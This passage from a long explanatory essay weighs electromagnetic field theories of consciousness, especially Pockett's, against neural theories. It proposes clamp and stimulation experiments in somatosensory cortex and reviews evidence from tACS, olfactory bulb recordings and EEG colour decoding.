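Researchers have applied fields inside living brains for years, mostly to control seizures. *In vivo modulation of hippocampal epileptiform activity with radial electric fields* (2003) describes fields from an electrode deep in the rat hippocampus. In *Seizure entrainment with polarizing low-frequency electric fields* (2009), Sunderam, Chernyy and colleagues tested a system that could record neural activity while applying a slowly changing field. A clamp would also have to record and apply a field at the same time, but neither group tried to hold the field at zero.

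Durand's group has since shown that activity can cross a cut in a living brain. *Epileptic Activity Propagation by Electric Field Coupling* (2021) reported that 54 per cent of epileptic spikes crossed a cut in the hippocampus, at 0.087 metres per second, and that an insulating layer in the cut blocked them. *Theta waves, neural spikes and seizures can propagate by ephaptic coupling* (Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) extended the finding to theta waves, a normal rhythm of the hippocampus.

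The obvious next step is a clamp in a living animal. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded Durand to develop one in rodents, under a grant that ran from September 2021 to June 2026, according to NIH's *Seizure control by electric field control*. The grant also covers research on how the clamp works and how the space between cells affects it. No results from living animals appear to be out yet, and the carbon nanotube work presented in December 2025 still used slices. Even a clamp that controlled seizures would leave Pockett's question open, because it is meant to change what the neurons do.

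### A protocol for one patch of somatosensory cortex

Touch is a good sense to start with because monkeys can learn to report a vibration on one fingertip, and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, has a separate patch for each finger. The protocol below is one way to run Pockett's test. Nobody has done it, and the numbers are rough.

The subject receives either a half-second 20 Hz vibration on a fingertip or no vibration, and reports whether there was one and how strong it was. The clamp covers a cube of cortex 2 mm on each side, in the area that responds to that finger. The finest field patterns that Pockett thinks matter repeat about every 1 mm, and controlling them requires electrodes no more than 0.5 mm apart. At a spacing of 0.4 mm, the cube needs 36 thin shafts with six contacts each, or 216 contacts in all.

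The current each contact must supply depends on the LFP. If the voltage varies through the depth of the cortex as a wave with an amplitude of 1 mV and a wavelength λ of 2 mm, its source density has an amplitude of:

σφ(2π/λ)² ≈ 3 microamperes per cubic millimetre

Each contact covers a cube 0.4 mm wide, so it has to supply up to about 190 nanoamperes, which is within the range Subramanian's group used. Spreading this current along a wire 0.4 mm long would reduce the field from 20 to about 5 millivolts per millimetre at a distance of 50 micrometres, so the contacts should be long and thin, as Zhang suggested.

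Additional shafts halfway between the others should only record. They show whether the clamp has removed the field between its contacts, which recordings from the clamped contacts cannot show. Both sides might agree that the clamp must remove at least 80 per cent of the LFP from 1 to 100 Hz at these midpoints. The clamp should not cancel faster signals, so that spikes stay visible. To keep the applied current out of the spike recordings, experimenters can measure the voltage difference between two electrodes placed where that current produces the same voltage, as Gluckman's group did.

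The experimenters then need a margin within which firing counts as unchanged. They could find the smallest change in vibration strength that the subject can detect and measure how much it changes the firing of cells in the patch. The margin could be half the resulting change in firing, with separate limits for firing rate, the timing of spikes within each vibration cycle and synchrony between cells. In animals, the experimenters would also check the synaptic currents by recording from inside a few cells.

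The whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the change should lie inside the margin. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small experiment would nearly always give that result. Suppose a cell fires about 20 spikes a second at random, and experimenters compare 200 one-second recordings with the clamp and 200 without. The interval would extend about 4.4 per cent either side of the measured change. If the margin were 5 per cent, few single cells would pass, so the test would have to use averages over groups of similar cells. Experimenters could also train a computer program to estimate the vibration strength from spikes in normal trials, and check that its estimates stay the same with the clamp on.

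The most important control is a replay. The experimenters record the clamp current and later inject the same current a quarter of a cycle late, which is 12.5 milliseconds at 20 Hz. The tissue receives as much current, but the current no longer cancels the field. For a steady 20 Hz wave, it makes the field about 41 per cent stronger. A field theorist should expect the clamp to remove the sensation and the replay to distort or strengthen it. If the current disturbs neurons regardless of its timing, the clamp and the replay should have similar effects. The experimenters should also clamp the patch for a neighbouring finger, which should not affect sensation in the tested finger. They should run all the conditions in random order without telling the subject which is which.

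The table applies only if the midpoint recordings confirmed that the field was gone in the clamp trials. Otherwise, the result is not evidence for or against any of the theories.

| Firing in the patch with the clamp on | Report with the clamp on | Report during the replay | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the margin | Normal | Normal | Strong evidence against Pockett's theory, if the field in this patch was supposed to carry the sensation |
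| Within the margin | Sensation fades or disappears | Normal or stronger | The best result for a field theory. Some unrecorded or later firing must have changed, because the report did, and a neural theorist has to explain why |
| Within the margin | Sensation fades or disappears | Fades in the same way | The current has probably affected cells nobody was recording from |
| Within the margin | Normal | Sensation changes | Injected current can disturb the sensation, but removing the field does not. Evidence against Pockett |
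| Outside the margin | Normal | Either | Still evidence against Pockett, because the sensation survived without its field |
| Outside the margin | Sensation fades or disappears | Normal, although firing changed just as much | Weak support for a field theory, since the two kinds of trial may have changed different cells |
| Outside the margin | Sensation fades or disappears | Fades in the same way | Does not separate the theories, because the change in firing can explain the loss |

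The firing margin matters most when the sensation disappears. If the sensation survives, the result counts against Pockett's theory even if the clamp disturbed some neurons, unless that disturbance happened to make up for the missing field. The experiment is therefore worth trying before anyone can meet the margin, because a crude clamp could still provide evidence against a field theory, though not for one. Tests in anaesthetised animals would be enough to find out how much of the field a clamp can remove before firing changes too much.

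Even if the subject reported the touch normally, Pockett could reply that the sensation might depend on a second touch area nearby, or on detail in the field finer than 0.4 mm. She would have to rule out these replies before the experiment, perhaps by agreeing that the clamp must cover every area where the LFP follows the subject's ratings. That could require several electrode arrays and greatly increase the risk of damage. Surgeons have placed small arrays in the somatosensory cortex of paralysed volunteers to give them a sense of touch from a robotic hand, but nobody has yet asked such a volunteer to report a touch while a circuit cancels the field.

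## Adding patterned fields from outside

An extracellular voltage clamp can cancel a field that nobody has mapped, because it opposes whatever voltage it measures. To add a field, experimenters have to design it first. It needs the right spatial pattern, about the same strength as the brain's own field, and timing that matches neural activity to within a few milliseconds. Experimenters also have to show that the added field changed experience other than by changing how neurons fire. Researchers have passed weak currents through the heads of many volunteers and sometimes changed what the volunteers perceived, but no experiment has met all these conditions.

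### A uniform field and an inverted one

Two of Pockett's seven predictions concern added fields. Prediction 5 is that a field with no spatial pattern will not affect experience, even if it varies over time, because the brain's own pattern is superimposed on it. Her evidence is that phones, hairdryers and MRI scanners do not affect consciousness, apart from flashes of light that people occasionally see in a scanner. Neural theorists expect much the same, as they do for McFadden's similar prediction.

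"Unpatterned" could mean that either the voltage or the field is uniform. Raising the voltage by the same amount everywhere adds no electric field, so every theory predicts no effect. In a uniform field, the voltage changes steadily across the tissue, so a long neuron aligned with the field has a different voltage outside each end. In brain slices, a uniform field of 1 volt per metre (V/m) shifts the membrane voltage at the cell body by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 millivolts, enough to alter the timing of some spikes. Neurons respond to the sum of the fields in the tissue, even though Pockett is right that the fields add without disturbing each other. If a uniform field changed what someone saw, prediction 5 would be wrong, and a neural theorist could attribute the change to the altered spikes.

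Pockett thinks that conscious fields have a negative layer at the surface of the cortex and two positive layers below it, with a neutral layer between the positive ones. Prediction 6 is that adding a field with exactly the same strength and the opposite sign in each layer should therefore abolish the experience. She considers this untestable for now, because nobody knows the precise patterns or how to generate them with hardware.

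Electrodes on the scalp could not produce the inverted pattern even if experimenters knew it, because the voltage from a broad outside source rises or falls steadily through the depth of the cortex. It cannot go from negative to zero and back to negative within 3 mm. Experimenters would have to put electrodes into the cortical layers, and a clamp could then do the same job while setting the current automatically.

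### How much detail gets through the head

Pockett's patterns, which vary over 1 to 3 mm, are too fine to impose from outside the head. A pattern from a source outside the tissue weakens with distance z by the factor given earlier for shielding, e^(−2πz/λ), where λ is the distance over which the pattern repeats. Much of the cortex lies about 15 mm below the scalp surface. At that depth, a pattern that repeats every 50 mm keeps about 15 per cent of its strength, but one that repeats every 10 mm keeps less than one part in 10,000. Imposing a 1 V/m pattern that repeats every 3 mm would require a field of about 4 × 10¹³ V/m at the scalp. Smaller electrodes would not help, because the skull blurs the pattern further. The field induced by a magnetic coil loses detail in much the same way.

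Temporal interference stimulation reaches deep targets by using two pairs of electrodes to pass currents at slightly different high frequencies, such as 2,000 and 2,010 Hz. Neurons respond poorly to currents this fast, but where the two fields overlap, their combined strength rises and falls ten times a second. In 2017, Nir Grossman and colleagues used this method in mice to drive cells in the hippocampus without driving the cortex above it. In the much larger human head, the area of overlap is at least a centimetre or so across.

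Temporal interference adds only two fast fields to the tissue, not a 10 Hz field. Cell membranes turn the rise and fall in the combined field's strength into a 10 Hz signal because they do not respond in exact proportion to the field. Since the slow signal begins in the neurons, this method is a poor way to show that a slow field affects experience directly.

The table gives rough figures for each method. One volt per metre is the same as one millivolt per millimetre.

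| Source of the field | Strength in the cortex | Finest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The brain itself | Roughly 0.5 to 5 V/m in strong rhythms, with up to about 20 reported in animals | Under 1 mm |
| Current through large scalp pads | Up to about 0.8 V/m at 2 milliamperes | Several centimetres |
| Current through small scalp electrodes | Usually under 0.5 V/m | 2 to 3 cm |
| Temporal interference | Usually under 0.5 V/m for the slow rise and fall | 1 cm or more |
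| Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) | About 100 V/m, for less than a millisecond | 1 to 2 cm |
| Electrodes inside the cortex | Whatever the experimenter chooses | Under 1 mm near the contacts |

The figure of 0.8 V/m comes from Yu Huang and colleagues, who in 2017 measured voltages inside the heads of ten patients with epilepsy. Currents applied to the scalp therefore produce fields near the bottom of the brain's own range. TMS fields, by contrast, are too strong. They are about five times stronger than the largest gradients McFadden cites, although he describes them as similar in magnitude to the brain's own fields, and they make neurons fire directly.

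### Proposals from McFadden, John and Keppler

McFadden predicted that radio-frequency or microwave fields applied from outside could strengthen or block the response that goes with the P300 wave, but no one has tested this. These fields change too fast for neurons to follow. A field at 1 gigahertz reverses direction every half a billionth of a second, while the membrane of a long neuron takes milliseconds to charge. Strong microwaves do affect tissue, but mainly by heating it. A current of a few hertz, close to the frequency of the P300, would test the idea better. Experimenters could vary its timing relative to the wave and see whether people responded more readily at one phase and less readily at the opposite one. As with the original prediction, though, a positive result would also fit neural theories.

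McFadden also says that fields from TMS coils and scanners are incoherent signals to the brain, so they may disrupt thoughts but cannot form them. On this view, existing devices can produce only the effects that neural theorists already expect.

Implanted electrodes could produce finer patterns than devices outside the head. They would suit a test of neuroscientist E. Roy John's theory, because part of the process it describes is deep in the brain. *Consciousness from neurons and waves* (John, 2004) proposes that signals converging on the thalamus set off coherent reverberation between the thalamus and cortex. According to John, if the reverberation lasts, it creates a resonating electromagnetic field that supports unified perception. Experimenters could try to disrupt the field's timing with a current from electrodes in the thalamus or cortex. However, a current strong enough to do so would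 probably also disrupt the reverberating neurons, and both John's theory and a neural theory would then predict a loss of perception.

*Laying the foundations for a theory of consciousness* (Keppler, 2024) proposes an experiment on a much smaller scale. In Keppler's theory, consciousness belongs to the zero-point field, the electromagnetic fluctuations that quantum physics predicts even in empty space. The brain gains access to it when glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, resonates with the field at 7.8 terahertz (7.8 trillion cycles per second) inside columns of cortex about 30 micrometres wide. Keppler rules out stimulation from outside the head because terahertz waves penetrate only a few hundred micrometres of tissue. *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* (2025) repeats this point. The 2024 paper instead suggests enclosing a 3-by-3 block of columns in somatosensory cortex with thin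 conducting plates. Plates 90 micrometres apart would allow only multiples of 1.67 terahertz between them, which excludes 7.8. The theory predicts that the person would then stop feeling touch, pain or warmth on the matching patch of skin.

The figure of 1.67 terahertz is based on the speed of the waves in a vacuum. In water, waves near 7.8 terahertz travel about two thirds as fast, so the permitted frequencies are about 1.1 terahertz apart and one of them falls very close to 7.8. Water also absorbs most of the energy of such waves within about 10 micrometres, so they could hardly bounce between the plates.

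A more basic problem is that Keppler describes the design as changing the field without changing the brain, but also expects the enclosed columns to stop functioning. A neural theorist would expect a loss of sensation if the columns stopped functioning for any reason. The plates would also cut nearly every sideways connection to the block, and the block is so small that the person might not notice its loss.

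### Ambiguous motion and currents in opposite phase

The human result that field theorists cite most readily comes from an ambiguous display. Two spots of light appear in opposite corners of an invisible rectangle, then two more in the other corners, and the pairs keep alternating. Viewers see the spots jump sideways at some times and up and down at others. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2018) explains that when viewers look at the centre, each side of the display goes to the opposite hemisphere. This makes the display useful, because each hemisphere can handle vertical motion by itself, but sideways motion requires the two to combine their information.

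Strüber, Rach and colleagues (2014), in *Antiphasic 40 Hz oscillatory current stimulation affects bistable motion perception*, passed a 40 Hz current through the back of the head on each side while people watched the display. When the two currents were in opposite phase, so that one peaked as the other reached its trough, people saw less sideways motion. A 6 Hz current had no effect, and neither did 40 Hz currents in phase. But the in-phase currents came through electrodes in different places, according to *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* (2021), so the two 40 Hz conditions differed in more than phase.

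The researchers had expected opposite phases to desynchronise the hemispheres, but EEG coherence between them increased. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation* (2013), a review from the same group, says that the recordings covered three minutes before and after the current, so they did not show what happened while people were watching. *No Evidence for Phase-Specific Effects of 40 Hz HD–tACS* (2018) points out that coherence measures only whether the delay between two signals stays constant, so two hemispheres that are always in opposite phase are perfectly coherent.

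*Selective Modulation of Interhemispheric Functional Connectivity by HD-tACS Shapes Perception* (Helfrich, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a better-controlled version with 14 people. The researchers placed small electrodes over both sides of the visual cortex, passed current for 20 minutes, and recorded EEG throughout. Each person received in-phase and opposite-phase currents on separate days. With a sham current, people saw sideways motion 48.7 per cent of the time. This rose by 1.4 per cent with in-phase currents and fell by 1.5 per cent with opposite-phase currents. The difference between the two was statistically significant but amounted to at most about two seconds per minute of viewing. Neither change was clearly different from zero (standard errors 1.9 and 1.5).

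Poom cites the opposite-phase result as evidence that fields are involved in conscious experience. Hunt and Jones argue more generally that if the brain's field were only a by-product, like the whistle of a steam train, manipulating it from outside would probably not change consciousness, yet various kinds of stimulation do change it.

This argument overlooks that an applied field can directly shift the voltage across a neuron's membrane, whether or not the brain's own field does anything useful. Hunt and Jones quote the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who compares brain waves to heart sounds. Doctors use heart sounds for diagnosis, but there is no evidence that the body uses them for anything. A hard blow to the chest can stop the heart, but that would not show that heart sounds help pump blood.

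Helfrich and colleagues' data suggest that the current acted through neurons. Coherence between the hemispheres rose with in-phase currents and fell with opposite phases, and the people whose coherence changed most also tended to show the largest change in perception. Some of the change in coherence persisted for up to about 20 minutes after the current stopped, but coherence had returned to normal by the time the researchers tested perception again. If people shown the display in the first few minutes after the current stops still saw less sideways motion, the effect would not require the applied field to be present. The brain's own field would still be altered along with its neurons, however, so this result would not distinguish field theories from neural ones.

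The result is also a problem for Pockett's theory. Strüber's main electrodes measured 5 by 7 cm, nearly 400 times the area of a 3 mm square. At the scale of Pockett's patterns, their field was close to uniform, except where the folds of each person's cortex varied it in ways no experimenter can choose. Under prediction 5, the field should have had no effect. If the effect is real, it fits a theory about large-scale fields better than Pockett's, and it fits a neural theory just as well.

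Studies of other ambiguous images have had mixed results. *Binding Mechanisms in Visual Perception and Their Link With Neural Oscillations* describes one in which a 60 Hz current made a rotating figure appear to switch direction more often, while a 10 Hz current did not. In another, current at each person's own alpha frequency reduced an illusory pairing of colour and motion, but only when applied over the left side of the head. *No Evidence for Phase-Specific Effects of 40 Hz HD–tACS* found that the phase of the 40 Hz current made no difference when people tracked several moving objects.

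*Modulation of tactile and visuotactile perception by transcranial alternating current stimulation* (Zokai, 2025), a Hamburg dissertation, extended the method to touch. When the motion of a series of touches was ambiguous, the phase of the current affected how long each interpretation lasted. When sight and touch together made the motion clear, phase had no effect on accuracy or sensitivity, although one analysis of response times found an effect. Perhaps weak currents can change perception when the stimulus is ambiguous but not when it is clear. That would fit the finding that they mainly influence neurons already close to firing.

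### What weak currents do to single neurons

Recordings in monkeys show this effect directly. In 2019, Matthew Krause and colleagues applied alternating current to the scalps of alert monkeys, much as researchers do with people, and recorded from single neurons. The current changed the timing of the neurons' firing but not its rate, even deep in the brain. In 2020, Luke Johnson and colleagues found that more neurons fired in time with the current as it grew stronger.

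An unchanged firing rate therefore does not mean that an experiment has held neural activity fixed. These currents alter the timing of firing, and the 40 Hz studies were about the timing of activity in the two hemispheres. The direction of the change also depends on what the neurons are already doing. In 2022, Krause's group reported that the current often weakened synchrony in cells that were already firing in step with one of the brain's own rhythms. The same field could therefore change firing in opposite ways in two people, which may explain why results in humans vary so much.

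In 2024, Pedro Vieira and colleagues found that temporal interference in monkeys also changed when neurons fired, but not how often. They estimated that it was 80 per cent weaker than other forms of non-invasive stimulation, and thought it better suited to disrupting rhythms than to imposing them.

### Effects that begin in the eye or the skin

Some effects of scalp currents begin in the eyes rather than the brain. In 2008, Ryota Kanai and colleagues reported that alternating current over the visual cortex made people see flickering light. The most effective frequency was higher in a lit room than in the dark, which seemed to match the rhythms of the visual cortex. Later experiments, including one by Kohitij Kar and Bart Krekelberg in 2012, traced the flashes to the retina, which is very sensitive to the current that spreads through the scalp to the eyes.

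Alternating current applied to the scalp can also affect the brain indirectly, by stimulating nerves in the skin. In 2019, Boateng Asamoah and colleagues showed in rats and people that the current's effects on the motor system could come from these nerves, whose rhythmic signals then drive the cortex. Skin nerves do not explain every effect, however, because when Vieira, Krause and Christopher Pack anaesthetised the scalps of monkeys in 2020, neurons in the hippocampus and visual cortex still fired in time with the current.

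Poom also counts visual and tactile sensations from low-frequency fields as support for field theories, but these sensations may come from the eye and the skin. Strüber's and Helfrich's participants reported no flashes, which makes a retinal explanation of their results less likely. However, a current too weak to cause visible flashes might still affect the retina. Switching between in-phase and opposite-phase currents can also change how much current reaches the eyes and skin. Researchers could numb the skin, measure the retina's electrical response, and add a control current that affects the eyes and scalp as much as the experimental current does but largely misses the visual cortex.

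### Two fields with the same effect on firing

Even with perfect controls for the eye and skin, comparing current with no current would not tell the theories apart, because the current changes both the field and the firing. Experimenters need to compare two added fields that have the same effect on firing but different patterns. Neural theorists expect the two fields to feel the same, but the fields should feel different if the pattern of the field carries the experience. Nobody has run this comparison.

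The electrode array from the protocol for clamping somatosensory cortex could make it possible, since it has 216 contacts. The experimenters would pass small currents through the contacts one at a time and measure how the firing of nearby cells changes. For weak currents, the effects should roughly add up:

ΔF = M I

Here I lists the current through each contact, ΔF lists the changes in firing, and M describes how strongly each contact affects each measurement. If there are more contacts than measurements, the experimenters can find a set of currents J, not all zero, for which M J = 0. Adding J to any other set of currents changes the field but not the measured firing:

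M (I + J) = M I

Suppose they measure the rate and timing of firing in 50 groups of cells, which gives 100 measurements. With 216 contacts and a distant return electrode, they have at least 116 independent patterns of this kind to choose from.

In each trial, the subject would feel the same vibration on a fingertip twice and say whether the two felt the same. Half the trials would use I for one vibration and I + J for the other, and the other half would use the same currents for both. A subject who was guessing would be right about half the time, and over 200 trials would rarely score above about 57 per cent. A score near 50 per cent would count against Pockett only if J changed the field at least as much as it changes between two vibrations that the subject can easily tell apart. The experimenters should also include a set of currents that does alter firing slightly, to check that the subject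 would notice a change that small.

The two patterns must produce matching firing in each group of cells, not just the same average across the patch. If one pattern excited cells for the left side of the fingertip and the other excited cells for the right, the averages could be identical, but a neural theorist would still expect a difference. The experimenters must confirm the match in new trials, because their estimate of M comes from noisy recordings. They would match firing only in the patch, leaving later areas free to change the report. The main remaining weakness is that unrecorded cells might fire differently under the two patterns, especially cells right beside a contact, where the field is strongest.

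The same array could test Pockett's view that hardware can generate a conscious field. If that view is right, recreating the field that accompanies a touch in a quiet patch of cortex should produce a sensation of touch, even if the cells there keep firing at their resting level. The arrays that give paralysed volunteers a sense of touch typically use pulses of tens of microamperes, which produce the sensation by making neurons fire. The clamp protocol needs less than 0.2 microamperes per contact. If a volunteer reliably felt a touch from currents that weak, with local firing unchanged, neural theorists would have trouble explaining it. If the volunteer felt nothing, that would count against Pockett only if both sides had agreed beforehand that 216 contacts reproduce the field in enough detail.

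A comparison in monkeys could test theories about larger fields without such a dense array. Experimenters would use an ordinary 10 Hz current in some trials and temporal interference between currents 10 Hz apart in others, adjusting both until the recorded neurons shifted their timing by the same amount. Only the ordinary current would itself add a 10 Hz field. If the animals' reports of an ambiguous display changed more with that current, a theory about slow, large-scale fields would gain some support. However, the ordinary current would have to be very weak to match the effect of temporal interference on the neurons, and the experimenters would need to rule out effects through the eyes and skin, which may respond differently to the two kinds of current.

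## Comparing the shape of the field with reported experience

Recording the field does not disturb neurons, so it avoids the main difficulty with cancelling or adding fields. Researchers have compared field patterns with smells, colours and remembered positions, and have often found a good match. But neurons generate the field, so even a perfect match could not show that the field matters to consciousness.

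### Why a complete recording could not favour the field

Let E be what a subject experiences, F the field, and N all the neural activity, including currents too weak to make a cell fire. I(E;F|N) is the amount of information F provides about E to someone who already knows N. Within one brain, the shapes and positions of the cells and the conductivity of the tissue hardly change from one moment to the next. Anyone who knew these and N could therefore calculate the field:

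F = f(N), so I(E;F|N) = 0

Even if field theory is true and experience is a pattern in the field, N still predicts the experience, because N determines the pattern. As shown earlier, an exact map of the voltage also reveals the currents, so a complete recording would favour neither side.

Real recordings capture only some of the neurons, so the field can predict experience better than the recorded neurons do simply because it averages over more cells. Suppose a person feels a faint touch on half of all trials, and the field plays no part in the experience. Each of the 1,000 cells in a patch of cortex responds more strongly when the person feels the touch, by a tenth of the standard deviation of its own random variation. If the cells vary independently, an experimenter who records n of them can guess whether the person felt the touch with a probability of Φ(0.05√n) of being correct, where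 Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| What the experimenter records | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 50 cells | 64% |
| 200 cells | 76% |
| All 1,000 cells | 94% |
| The field, if it adds up all 1,000 cells equally | 94% |

An experimenter who recorded from 50 cells would find that the field predicts the touch much better than the cells do, even though the field is assumed to have no effect. Real neurons share some of their random variation, which would make the gap smaller. Experimenters can test whether averaging explains the field's advantage by recording from more and more cells. If the advantage shrinks, averaging is probably the cause. If some of it remains, the most likely reason is synaptic currents, which the field reflects and spikes do not.

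Hunt and Jones cite a 2016 paper by Koch and colleagues for the claim that local EEG activity tracks conscious perception better than synchronous firing does. They take this as evidence that fields unify perception. But each EEG electrode picks up synaptic currents from an enormous number of cells, so a neural theorist would expect the same result.

Field theorists could still appeal to simplicity. If a short rule linked the shape of the field to experience, and nobody could find an equally short rule for neural activity, that would be a reason to take the field seriously, even though it adds no information beyond the neural activity. Researchers could look for such a rule by asking people how similar two experiences are, then checking whether similar experiences go with similar fields. A neural theorist could reply that the field is a weighted sum of neural currents, and that the brain may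 use the same sum. The argument from simplicity would be strongest if a field theorist stated the rule before seeing the data.

### Pockett's layered field

Pockett comes closest to stating such a rule. She bases it on the anatomy of motor areas, which she thinks produce unconscious fields. Most of the cortex has six layers, but motor areas are traditionally thought to lack the fourth.

In her proposed pattern, layer 1 at the surface is negative, layers 2/3 and 5/6 are positive, and layer 4 between them, which contains mostly stellate cells, is neutral. Her first prediction is that an area must be able to produce this pattern to produce experience, though an area that can produce it may still not be conscious. She also suggests that differences in the thickness of the layers could make one sense feel different from another.

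Pockett proposed looking for the pattern by lowering 10 to 12 fine glass electrodes into the cortex of a small waking animal, with their tips about 0.2 mm apart in depth. Experimenters would stimulate a sense organ, record the local field potentials (LFPs), and check whether the pattern weakened under anaesthesia. Dye spots would later confirm which layer each tip had reached. Pockett knew of no suitable recordings in waking mammals when she wrote in 2012, although researchers had been recording across the layers of awake monkeys' cortex since the 1990s.

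There is a problem with using voltage to look for a neutral layer. In a wide patch of cortex where activity varies only with depth z, the general equation given earlier reduces to:

I = −σ d²φ/dz²

If layer 4 contributes no net current (I = 0), the voltage changes linearly across the layer, so with 0.4 mV on both sides, layer 4 would also be at 0.4 mV. For layer 4 to be at zero while the tissue 0.2 mm above and below is at 0.4 mV, its cells would have to draw in about 6 microamperes per cubic millimetre, twice the peak current in the earlier protocol for clamping a 1 mV wave. A zero reading in layer 4 would therefore suggest strong currents there rather than none. In a very narrow patch the voltage would dip somewhat without any current in layer 4, but the prediction makes more sense as a claim about where current enters and leaves cells. Experimenters can estimate where this happens from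 voltages at successive depths, a method called current source density analysis.

This method shows that layer 4 is far from neutral when signals first arrive. In 1998, Charles Schroeder and colleagues reported that the earliest strong currents in V1 of awake monkeys were in layer 4. Fibres from the thalamus contact stellate cells and parts of pyramidal cells there. Pockett could answer that this first wave of activity is unconscious, and that her pattern should appear only with the feedback that follows.

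Her prediction fits feedback activity a little better. In 2013, Matthew Self and colleagues recorded from V1 while monkeys looked at a figure on a textured background. The later currents, which they attributed to feedback, entered cells mainly in layers 1, 2 and 5. Layer 4 was comparatively quiet, as she predicts. But she also predicts that current flows out of cells in layer 5, and the recordings show it flowing in.

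### The areas Pockett rules out

Because the pattern requires six layers, Pockett concludes that many parts of the brain cannot generate experience. Her list includes the motor and premotor cortex, several areas on the inner surface of each hemisphere, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, part of the olfactory cortex and everything below the cortex.

People can lose much of the cerebellum or hippocampus and remain conscious, which seems to support her theory. But people also remain conscious after losing V1, so remaining conscious without an area does not show that the area contributed nothing to consciousness. Neural theorists can also explain the cerebellum finding in other ways, such as by its lack of long-range feedback loops.

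Her best evidence about motor areas is the 2009 stimulation study by Michel Desmurget and colleagues, described earlier. Parietal stimulation made patients want to move, while premotor stimulation made them move without believing they had. The parietal cortex has a clear layer 4, which the premotor cortex lacks, but the two areas also differ in their connections and functions, so a neural theorist could explain the result in many other ways.

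Other stimulation studies fit less well. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, part of Brodmann area 6, which is on Pockett's list. Some patients reported an urge to move. In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the cingulate cortex of two patients, in or near another area on the list. Both described a sense of an approaching challenge and a determination to get through it. Pockett could say that the pulses travelled along axons and produced the experience elsewhere. That may be right, but the pulses in Desmurget's study could have spread the same way, so parietal stimulation does not show that the parietal cortex generates the wish to move.

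The motor cortex may have a layer 4 after all. In 2014, Naoki Yamawaki and colleagues found a thin band of cells in the mouse motor cortex that receive input from the thalamus and send most of their output to layers 2/3, as expected of layer 4. This undermines the anatomical contrast behind her hypothesis but does not refute the hypothesis. The cells have dendrites like those of pyramidal cells, so their dipoles may not cancel as those of stellate cells do. Someone would have to record the currents in this band to find out whether it is neutral.

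Pockett also says her hypothesis could identify which animals can be conscious. It rules out birds, whose brains have no six-layered cortex, but Poom points out that crows show signs of consciousness much like those in mammals. In the best-known experiment, published by Andreas Nieder and colleagues in 2020, two crows reported whether they had seen a faint square. Some neurons responded at first to the square, but later activity matched the bird's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Pockett accepts similar evidence from monkeys when she cites experiments on binocular rivalry, so she would need a reason to reject it in crows. Crows are therefore a serious problem for her hypothesis, but not for field theories in general, because another arrangement of cells might generate a suitable field.

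### Smells in rabbits

The neurobiologist Walter Freeman spent years recording from grids of electrodes on rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the first stage in the brain's processing of smell. Poom reproduces a recording from 60 of these electrodes. While a rabbit recognises a smell, they all show a wave with the same frequency, but its size varies from place to place. The voltage at electrode k is roughly:

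vₖ(t) = aₖ cos(2πft)

The frequency f is the same across the grid, but the amplitudes a₁ to a₆₀ form a contour map that differs between smells. This is close to what a field theorist would hope for, because it links the content of a perception to the spatial shape of a field.

However, Freeman found that when rabbits learned to recognise a new smell, the maps for smells they already knew changed as well. He concluded that the maps reflect what a smell means to the animal, not just which chemical is present. If the old smells still felt the same to the rabbits, no single map can be identical with the experience of a smell. A field theorist could reply that the old smells now felt different, but rabbits cannot confirm this.

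The maps are also a problem for Pockett's rule that only six-layered cortex can be conscious. They are one of the best-known examples of a field pattern that matches a perception, but they come from the olfactory bulb, which is not six-layered cortex.

### Colours in people

Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements*, used EEG recordings to predict the colour on a screen. Poom writes that EEG recordings can predict the colour a person experiences, which is not quite the same thing. The researchers showed 30 people two striped patches at a time, one on each side, for 300 milliseconds. Each patch had one of 48 colours and one of 48 orientations, and people had to remember both. The researchers sorted the colours into 12 groups and trained a computer program to recognise the groups from 17 electrodes at the back of the head.

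The program could identify colours better than chance from 115 to 875 milliseconds after the patches appeared. The most useful electrodes were on the opposite side of the head from the patch, as expected for visual processing. The program also tended to confuse neighbouring colours, so a map of its errors arranged the colours in a rough circle, like the colour wheel. A field theorist could use this kind of similarity structure in an argument from simplicity.

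The program used 20 successive measurements from each electrode, so it drew on changes over time as well as spatial shape. A version that used only the spatial pattern at each moment was less accurate. The program could also recognise the colours of distracting patches that people did not have to attend to or report. This was useful to Hajonides and colleagues, who wanted to rule out verbal labels and preparation for the answer, but it is a drawback for a test of consciousness because the same signal might appear even when someone does not consciously see the colour.

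A better test would keep the colour on the screen fixed while its appearance changed. Experimenters could use binocular rivalry between a red patch and a green one, or place the same grey patch on backgrounds that made it look reddish or greenish. A program trained on ordinary colours would then have to identify, from the field, the colour people said they saw. Even perfect accuracy would not favour the field over the currents that produce it, but it would connect the field with experience and not just with the stimulus.

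### Remembered places in monkeys

Another argument for field theories concerns stability. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (Heiney, Józsa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the cells that respond to a given stimulus gradually change over days or weeks. If the field stayed the same while the cells changed, it might seem a better candidate than the cells for the basis of a stable experience.

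In *Beyond dimension reduction*, Pinotsis and Miller (2022) looked for such stability across trials. Two monkeys had to remember one of six positions for 750 milliseconds and then look towards it. The researchers analysed recordings from 32 electrodes in the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements. At one electrode, for one remembered position, 81 per cent of the comparisons between trials showed a significant correlation in the estimated field, against 77 per cent for the estimated neural activity. The field did significantly better at 11 to 27 per cent of the electrodes, depending on the position. At over half of the electrodes, a program could also identify the remembered position from the field better than chance.

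Pinotsis and Miller analysed LFPs, used a model to estimate the neural activity behind them, and then calculated the field from that estimate. They also calculated the field directly from the LFPs. They reported that the field identified positions better than neural activity did, but they were comparing the field calculated directly from the LFPs with the model's estimate of neural activity, which captured only about 40 per cent of the variation in the recordings. Poom cites this work as evidence that electrical signals represent memories more stably than variable neural firing does, but the study did not compare the field with the firing of individual neurons.

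Calculating a field also smooths the data, which can make it look more stable. Suppose the signal at nine neighbouring sites is the same but each site has its own random noise, and the activity at any one site correlates at 0.2 between trials. If someone averages the nine sites, the correlation rises to:

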